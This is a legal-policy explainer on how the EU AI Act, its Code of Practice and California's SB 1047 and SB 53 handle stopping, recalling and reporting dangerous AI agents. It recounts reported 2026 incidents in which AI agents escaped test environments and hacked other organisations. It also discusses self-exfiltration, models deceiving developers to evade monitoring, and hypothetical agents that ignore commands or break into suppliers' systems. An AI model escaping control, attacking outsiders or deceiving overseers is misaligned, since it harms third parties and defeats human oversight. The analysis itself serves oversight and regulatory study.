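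Companies have the same right to a hearing here as in national cases, with the same exception for urgency. The Act does not specify how the AI Office should combine an urgent order with the slower steps of preliminary findings and access to the file. The Commission was still drafting detailed rules for these proceedings in November 2026. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment on time limits.

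To make companies obey, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. In national cases, the Act leaves much of the enforcement to each country's own law on penalties.

### Restricting or recalling a model

Article 93 lets the Commission act against a general-purpose model as a whole. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can request that a provider:

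- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

Although the Act uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

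Only the request to reduce a systemic risk requires an earlier evaluation of the model. The article's only condition for restriction, withdrawal and recall is that they be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could in theory go straight to a recall. But it would probably ask for documents first, then test the model, and use a recall only if milder steps had failed, because it has to be able to defend its decision in court.

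None of these steps has a fixed timetable. When the Commission asks for documents or access to a model, it sets the deadline. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure, and it can accept binding commitments instead of requesting measures against a systemic risk. The provider has the usual right to a hearing, and the Commission can use the urgency exception.

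Others can start the process. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A company that builds on a model, such as the maker of the returns assistant, can complain about the model's provider. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers.

A recall under Article 93 would be the broadest power to stop AI systems in the Act, because it would take down every product that runs on the model. A restriction is more flexible. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for German software teams, suggests that a restriction could make certain model versions or functions unavailable in the EU, and advises firms to prepare to switch to another model.

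It is also unclear what recalling a model involves, because the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. By analogy, a provider whose customers use its model over the internet could cut off their access. A provider that has published its model for download cannot disable the copies on other people's computers.

### What is in force

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by a year or more but kept the original start date for the authorities' powers.

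| Article | Subject | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| 20 | Provider's duty to correct or stop a faulty high-risk system | Same as Article 14 | Same as Article 14 |
| 26 | Duties of deployers of high-risk systems | Same as Article 14 | Same as Article 14 |
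| 73 | Reporting of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 79 | National procedure for systems that present a risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | Commission's measures against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

In the table, "listed uses" are those in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. "Products" are goods covered by their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, where the AI is a safety component or is itself the product.

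Article 73 already applies, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027. Until then, Articles 73, 80 and 82 and most of Article 83 probably have few or no systems to apply to.

Article 79 covers every AI system within the Act's scope, but for now the breaches that an authority can find are mainly banned practices and transparency failures. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus added more that took effect on 2 December 2026.

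Even after December 2027, many high-risk systems will stay outside the rules, because the Act will not apply to operators of systems already on the market unless the design changes significantly after the start date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties.

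### Which countries have named their authorities

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list gave contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. In the spring, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page showed three of the eight still waiting for a final national decision. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a country that fails to appoint an authority.

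The Future of Life Institute looked more closely at national laws and drafts. The table below gives its results as of 17 June 2026, about six weeks before Article 79 began to apply. Each country needs a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test AI systems before sale.

| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities appointed (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
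| Draft law or announcement, or only one authority appointed (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority appointed (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The number had probably risen by December. The lower house of Poland's parliament had passed its law on 11 June, and a German bill naming the Federal Network Agency was waiting for parliament. Spain appears in the middle row only because it had not yet decided on its notifying authority. Its dedicated AI supervisory agency, which has existed since 2023, can already act as a market surveillance authority.

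The two lists sometimes differ. For example, the Commission presented Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre as a confirmed contact point, but the Future of Life Institute found only a government report proposing it for the role.

Countries have also organised the work differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. In Italy the National Cybersecurity Agency has the role, so the Garante, which stopped ChatGPT and DeepSeek, is not the country's main authority under the AI Act. A company or customer who wants to report a dangerous agent may first have to find out which office is responsible.

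If the shoe shop is in Belgium, no general AI authority could have given it an order in June, because Belgium had not yet appointed one. The Belgian government expected to appoint its postal and telecoms regulator. The Irish authorities could still have ordered the Irish software firm to correct the returns assistant, and the firm would then have had to correct it in Belgium too. A country without an authority therefore gets some protection from authorities elsewhere in the EU, if the company is in a country that has one or another authority finds the same fault in its own market.

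By contrast, all 27 countries had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies can request documents and tests of high-risk systems, but only through a market surveillance authority.

### Orders given so far

Press reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to mention any order by a national authority under Article 79. This is weak evidence that no authority has issued one, since the article does not require authorities to publish their orders, and the press could easily miss a case about a small company.

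The Commission has not ordered any model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the two cases that have attracted the most attention, those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies' AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson on 6 December as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to the Bloomberg report the article draws on.

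The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Cornelißen reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers at the end of that month.

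On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a journalist who had asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considered a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Regnier announced no action under Article 93 that day, so his remark is better understood as a warning.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the requests to leading providers cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission was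 then still collecting information, more than two months after receiving its powers.

Staffing may be part of the reason. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is not many for testing the models of more than 30 companies, even though most will never need a full evaluation.

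The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption might cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

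The exemption would be easier to overcome if the escaped model was already on sale, because its provider would then have continuing duties to assess and reduce the model's risks. But withdrawing the model would only end its supply to customers in the EU, and the company could keep running it in its own laboratory. To change how a company tests its models, the Commission would have to use its power to demand measures against systemic risk, which it can do only after an evaluation of the model.

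## The duty of companies in the EU to stop a system and report incidents

The AI Act requires companies to take some actions without an order from an authority. A company that uses a high-risk AI system must stop using it if it appears dangerous, and the company that made the system must correct it and report serious incidents.

The duties to stop and correct a system start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate reporting duties.

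### When a deployer must suspend a system

The shoe shop's returns assistant is not a high-risk system. But suppose the shop also buys a hiring agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, invites some to an interview and rejects the rest. The Act classes the selection of job applicants as a high-risk use, so the shop would have the duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

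Article 26(5) requires the shop to monitor the agent on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and to suspend the agent in certain circumstances.

The shop needs only "reason to consider" that there is a problem. It does not need proof, and nobody needs to have been harmed yet. If the manager notices that the agent has turned down every applicant over 50, that is probably enough, even though there could be an innocent explanation.

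The duty applies only if a company suspects that using the agent "in accordance with the instructions" may create a risk. The word "may" sets a low bar, but the duty might not cover risks that arise only when the instructions are not followed.

The risk must be of the kind described in Article 79, an unacceptable danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Age discrimination would qualify. An authority's order under Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, but the duty in Article 26(5) does not, so the shop may have to suspend an agent before any authority has grounds to order it to.

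The shop must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and suspend its use of the agent. The Act gives no deadline in hours. Grammatically, "without undue delay" applies only to the duty to inform. The duty to suspend has no grace period, so the shop would presumably have to stop the agent at once, without waiting for a reply.

Article 26 does not specify when the suspension ends. The shop can probably restart the agent once it no longer has reason to expect a risk, for example after the provider supplies a repaired version. No authority has to approve the restart.

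The duty applies to the system, so the shop has to stop using every instance of the hiring agent, even if only one went wrong. It covers only the shop's own use, so other employers with the same agent can keep using it until they have reason to suspect a risk themselves.

The plain-language summary at the top of the Commission's page mentions the duty to inform providers and authorities but leaves out the duty to suspend. It is not legally binding, but a small business that reads only the summary could miss its most urgent duty.

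### Agents used within and outside their instructions

Suppose the shop follows the instructions exactly, but the agent starts searching applicants' social media accounts and rejecting women who appear to be pregnant, which the provider never intended. The shop must still suspend the agent, because "in accordance with the instructions" describes how the shop uses the agent. The same should apply if an applicant hides text in a CV that tricks the agent into ranking him first. Any other reading would make the duty almost useless for agents, since a misbehaving agent nearly always does something that its instructions did not foresee.

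Suppose the instructions require a person to confirm every rejection, but the shop finds this too slow and turns the confirmation step off. Overnight, the agent rejects 300 applicants, nearly all of them women. Read literally, Article 26(5) may not require the shop to suspend the agent, because the danger came from using it against the instructions. On that reading, the shop would avoid a duty that it would have had if it had followed the instructions and the agent had still proved dangerous.

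Article 26(1) still requires the careless shop to use the system as instructed, so it must at least turn the confirmation step back on. It has also broken the Act, which gives the authority a ground for an order under Article 79. The shop might well have reason to think that the agent would discriminate even with the confirmation step, since a busy manager may approve whatever the agent suggests. In that case it must suspend the agent after all.

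A deployer might also use a system for a different purpose. If the shop used its returns assistant to sort job applications, the assistant would become a high-risk system. Under Article 25, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 amendments, the shop would then count as the assistant's provider. The software firm would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but it would have to cooperate with the shop and give it reasonable technical access. The shop would have to correct any fault, and if it could not, its only realistic option would be to stop the assistant.

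The wording of Article 26(5) also gives providers some influence over their customers' duties, because the provider writes the instructions. A provider that rules out more uses in the instructions, probably to limit its own liability, reduces the number of situations in which its customers must suspend the system.

Under a separate sentence in Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This sentence does not mention the instructions, so it probably also applies to a deployer that did not follow them. But it requires only a report, and the duty to suspend is still limited to risks from use that follows the instructions.

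### Which agents are high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Besides hiring, the Act lists uses such as education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. It also covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure or in certain products. An agent that decides who receives housing benefit would count as high-risk, as would one that keeps an electricity grid within safe limits.

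The duty to suspend covers an agent that sorts CVs, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, but it would not cover most of the agents that companies use every day. An agent that writes software, answers customers or pays invoices is normally outside the list, even if it could empty the company's bank account. The agents that got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations in 2026 would probably not be covered either, since cybersecurity testing is not a listed use.

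Providers cannot claim the exemption for narrow preparatory tasks if their system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, interests or behaviour. Most hiring agents that rank candidates do this, so they would not qualify.

Agents for general office work are harder to classify. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider could sell an agent for "any office task" and rule out hiring in its terms. A customer who used it for hiring anyway could become the provider under Article 25. If the advertising showed the agent choosing between job applicants, the original provider would find it much harder to rely on that exclusion.

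The shoe shop therefore has no duty under Article 26 to stop the returns assistant when it pays false refunds or gives out addresses. The leaked addresses are a personal data breach under the GDPR, and the shop would normally have to report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours. This deadline is shorter than any in the AI Act for the same event.

### The stop button and the provider's duty to correct

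Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The safe state for an agent is not always obvious. If somebody stops the hiring agent while it is sending 200 emails, some candidates may have interview invitations that the agent never entered in the calendar. Messages an agent has scheduled may also still go out after it stops, and other programs it started may keep running. The provider has to work out these details in advance.

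The Act does not require a separate stop button for each instance. Cancelling one instance would be a way to "intervene", but a provider that offered only a single switch for the whole system would probably comply too. The Act also does not expressly require someone to watch the agent at all hours, so an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening might keep running until Monday.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. The maker of the hiring agent could comply by repairing it or by turning it off for every customer, and the Act initially leaves that choice to the company.

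The provider's duty to correct or disable a system depends on a breach of the Act, not on risk alone. If the system presents a risk under Article 79, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. In practice the difference may be small, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and a dangerous system will usually fail at least one of these requirements. If it does not, the authority can use Article 82, which covers compliant systems that are still dangerous.

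Deployers and providers can trigger each other's duties. When the shoe shop reports that the hiring agent discriminates by age, the provider has to investigate. If it finds a breach, it has to tell the other employers that use the agent. Those employers then have reason to consider that there is a risk, so they must suspend the agent. A single report could therefore stop a system everywhere without any order, if each company carries out its duties.

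Distributors must likewise stop selling a high-risk system if they have reason to think it does not meet the requirements. If they have already sold it, they must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that someone else in the supply chain does.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. If the system is an agent, these logs may be the only way to find out which instance went wrong and what it did.

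### Reporting serious incidents under Article 73

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

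Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it.

The provider must report an incident within 15 days at the latest, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. These appear to be calendar days, since the Act uses "working days" elsewhere. If the provider does not have all the facts in time, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

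The time limit for reporting starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, even if nobody has yet proved what the system's role was. If the shoe shop knows about an incident for two weeks before it tells the provider, the wording leaves it unclear whether the provider's time is already running. More likely, the phrase refers to cases where the deployer has to send the report itself because it cannot reach the provider.

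After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for agents because stopping an instance may delete its memory, which could be the best evidence of why it misbehaved. The rule should not delay an urgent stop by much, since the provider does not need the authorities' permission, but a careful provider would save the memory first.

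The authority must then take "appropriate measures" under the 2019 regulation on product checks within seven days of receiving the report. Article 79, by contrast, sets no deadline for the authority's response to a dangerous system. If the shop's manager discovers the age discrimination on 1 March 2028 and tells the provider the same day, the provider must report it by 16 March. The authority must act within seven days of the report, so by 23 March at the latest. If the incident were a failure of critical infrastructure, the two steps would take at most nine days.

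The seven-day deadline is hard to reconcile with the company's right to be heard, which normally gives it at least 10 working days to respond before an order. An authority that wants to order a recall within seven days would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases, or choose a milder measure that needs no hearing. It may also take no action. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it".

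Article 73 requires some providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. These are providers of systems for listed uses who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and providers of AI in medical devices.

### The Commission's guidance on Article 73

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and accepted comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

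According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), incident reports should give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable for their systems. The draft includes a reporting template and explains how Article 73 relates to reporting duties in other laws. The law firm Hunton lists the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction, which include misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

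An agent that behaves unexpectedly has caused a serious incident only if the behaviour also leads to one of the listed harms. The first half of the definition, "unexpected behaviour", would by itself cover most of what goes wrong with agents.

Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that industry has criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. For example, a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. If an agent shut down a city's water pumps for six hours and engineers then restarted them, a company could argue that the disruption was reversible and the two-day limit did not apply. If someone became ill, the incident might still count, but the provider would then have up to 15 days to report it.

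### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models. They must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures. The article sets no deadline in days. In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

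The Commission has published a reporting template for these providers too. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for companies not to report incidents, although a report can still lead to an investigation.

The deadlines for models are in the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up to help providers show that they comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A provider that has not signed still has to report without undue delay, but it has not agreed to a specific deadline.

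The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), mostly uses the same limits as Article 73 and adds one for cybersecurity:

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | No separate limit | 5 days |
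| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |
| Authority's time to act after the report | 7 days | None set |

The reporting period under the Code starts later than the one under Article 73. It starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, not when it learns of the incident. If hackers attack a hospital using an unidentified AI agent, the agent's maker may read about the attack in the news weeks before it discovers that its agent was used. To shorten that gap, signatories promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also promise to make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report problems.

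The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done or plans to do, and anything it recommends that the authorities do. A full analysis of the causes can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

These are duties to provide information. Article 55 has no equivalent of the deployer's duty to suspend a system. Another part of the Code commits signatories to restrict or withdraw a model if they no longer consider its systemic risks acceptable, but each company makes that judgement for itself. If a company decides to keep the model running, the Commission has to use its powers under Article 93 to have it restricted or withdrawn.

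### Models that escape control

The Code expressly covers "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to a place outside its developer's control. It treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, like a cyberattack, so the company has five days to report it. That is a long time if a copy is already running elsewhere, because the developer and the authority may both be unable to turn it off.

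An agent can also escape without copying itself, for example by getting out of its test environment and using the internet while the model stays on the company's servers. If the agent then hacks another organisation, that is a cyberattack and the five-day limit applies. If it does nothing harmful, there may be no serious incident to report.

OpenAI's reports to the AI Office in 2026 show how much this distinction matters. In July, the company's agents escaped during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this incident. It did not report two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw.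 In the other, the agents had used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. If OpenAI is right, there was probably no serious incident. The answer is less clear if the researchers are right, because an attempted attack might not count as a breach. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, and noted that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be.

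### Near misses and other criticism

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty is that the definition of a reportable incident requires harm to have occurred. If an agent got into the control system of a power station and an engineer disconnected it before it changed anything, the authorities would have good reason to want to know, but the incident would not have led to any of the listed harms.

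The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under this commitment, companies do not have to report near misses on their own. Near misses appear only in the background information of a report on a serious incident that did happen, and only if the company has found a pattern that seems connected to that incident.

The gap is smaller for high-risk systems. A deployer must inform the authority as soon as it has reason to expect a risk, and a provider must do so when it becomes aware of one, even if nobody has been harmed. If the agent in the power station were a high-risk system, its deployer or provider would probably have to report the near miss, though not as a serious incident. The gap is widest for ordinary agents and general-purpose models.

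Another argument for the narrow definition is that agents often do odd things, and if companies reported every one, a small AI Office might miss the reports that matter. This concern justifies reporting only the worst near misses, such as an agent getting into a power station's systems, much better than it justifies leaving out all near misses.

Others criticise how much the rules leave to the companies. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an early academic article, asks how anyone can apply a uniform threshold when reporting depends on someone first classifying the incident as serious.

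The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Code of Practice leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives providers of the most capable models some leeway.

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide what to report, when and how after their AI systems break out, and that governments are demanding change. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies their agents broke into.

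The Commission can make up for some of this by asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. But it can ask about a particular incident only if it knows the incident happened. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers therefore call for the EU to be able to check providers' claims for itself.

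The Act's exemption for research before a model's release may also leave escapes during testing unreported. But the Code's signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include the time before release. A company that has signed may therefore have promised to report an escape from its laboratory even if the Act does not require it to.

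The Commission also asked the two companies about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The reporting deadlines in both Article 73 and the Code run only from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If an agent's misbehaviour goes unnoticed for a month, the company can report it a month after it happened and still meet the deadline.

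## California's turn from shutdown duties to incident reports

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to report certain incidents to the state but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

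### The full shutdown in SB 1047

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered some large fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further.

Before training such a model, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant that all of the following stopped operating:

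- the training of the model
- the model itself, if the developer controlled it
- every derivative of the model that the developer controlled

Derivatives included exact copies, modified copies and copies combined with other software. A full shutdown would have stopped the shoe shop's returns assistant too, but not copies of the model that other people had downloaded. The bill did not require developers to be able to stop individual instances.

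The bill also required the developer to write a safety protocol that described in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown. It let the developer set those conditions and did not define "promptly". The developer had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if an electricity company relied on the model.

Companies that run large computing clusters and rent them out would also have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer used to train or run its models. If a developer could not or would not stop its own model, the owner of the machines could have stopped it.

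No official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The state's attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. The bill gave the attorney general a strong ground for seeking one, because it banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

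If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted without a user's request or because its weights escaped.

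### The arguments over the bill and the veto

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026 that eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and that some technology executives had called them science fiction. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. The law firm Mintz (2025) attributes the veto to concerns about the bill's broad scope and strict enforcement, including the "kill switch".

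In his veto message, Newsom instead objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The objection has some force, since smaller models can also do damage. But it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed, because that law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

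Supporters of SB 1047 argued that a state should prepare for an attack before it happens. They renewed the argument after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have started mandatory audits of companies' safety practices. Wiener said he believed it would have covered the incident.

Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty, because the agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed. The attorney general would still have had to show that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The shutdown capability would have helped much less, because a developer has no reason to shut down a model if it doesn't know that the model is attacking someone. KQED reports that Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the attack to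 its own test.

Two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret it. Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

### Whom SB 53 covers

Newsom signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two groups of developers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.
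- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months.

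SB 53 allows fines only against large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that had raised enough money to train a huge model would have to report an incident, but it would face no fine under this law for failing to do so.

Neither the shoe shop nor the software firm that made the returns assistant has duties under SB 53. The AI company does if its model is above the threshold. The law applies to models, so it covers an agent only through the model it runs on.

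### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Incident | Harm required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm resulting from that risk | Must fit the definition of catastrophic risk |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury | None |
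| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | Must happen outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

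- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The bar for injury is much lower. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if one person breaks a finger as a result, but probably not if it causes $900 million of damage and no injuries, unless the model also deceived its developer.

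If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, SB 53 would require the company to report it as a critical safety incident only if someone was hurt or the model had used deception that showed an increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report such copying, even if the copy has done nothing yet.

Late amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

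### The two deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

The report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Companies do not have to report what they have done to stop the model. The EU's rules for the most capable models, by contrast, require companies to report possible corrective measures.

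If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. If a model escaped its developer's control and interfered with railway signals, there would be an imminent risk of death. But if no train had crashed yet and the model had not also deceived its developer, there might be no critical safety incident. SB 53 might therefore not require the developer to call the railway, though any sensible company would do so immediately.

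### One incident that must be reported and one that need not be

Suppose the AI company uses an agent, built on its own frontier model, to direct forklifts in its warehouse. On 3 March the agent stops obeying commands and keeps the forklifts moving. One breaks a worker's foot before somebody cuts the power.

Because the company has lost control of a frontier model and this has caused a bodily injury, it must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services by 18 March. If the trucks were still moving and workers could not get out, it would also have to alert an authority such as the fire service within 24 hours.

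Now suppose the company asks another agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent breaks into 40 suppliers' computers and copies their confidential price lists, which costs the suppliers $5 million in total. An engineer notices and stops the agent.

This does not fit any of the four kinds:

- Nobody took or altered the model's weights.
- The damage was far below $1 billion, and nobody died.
- The company lost control of the agent, but nobody was injured.
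- The agent did not deceive its developer.

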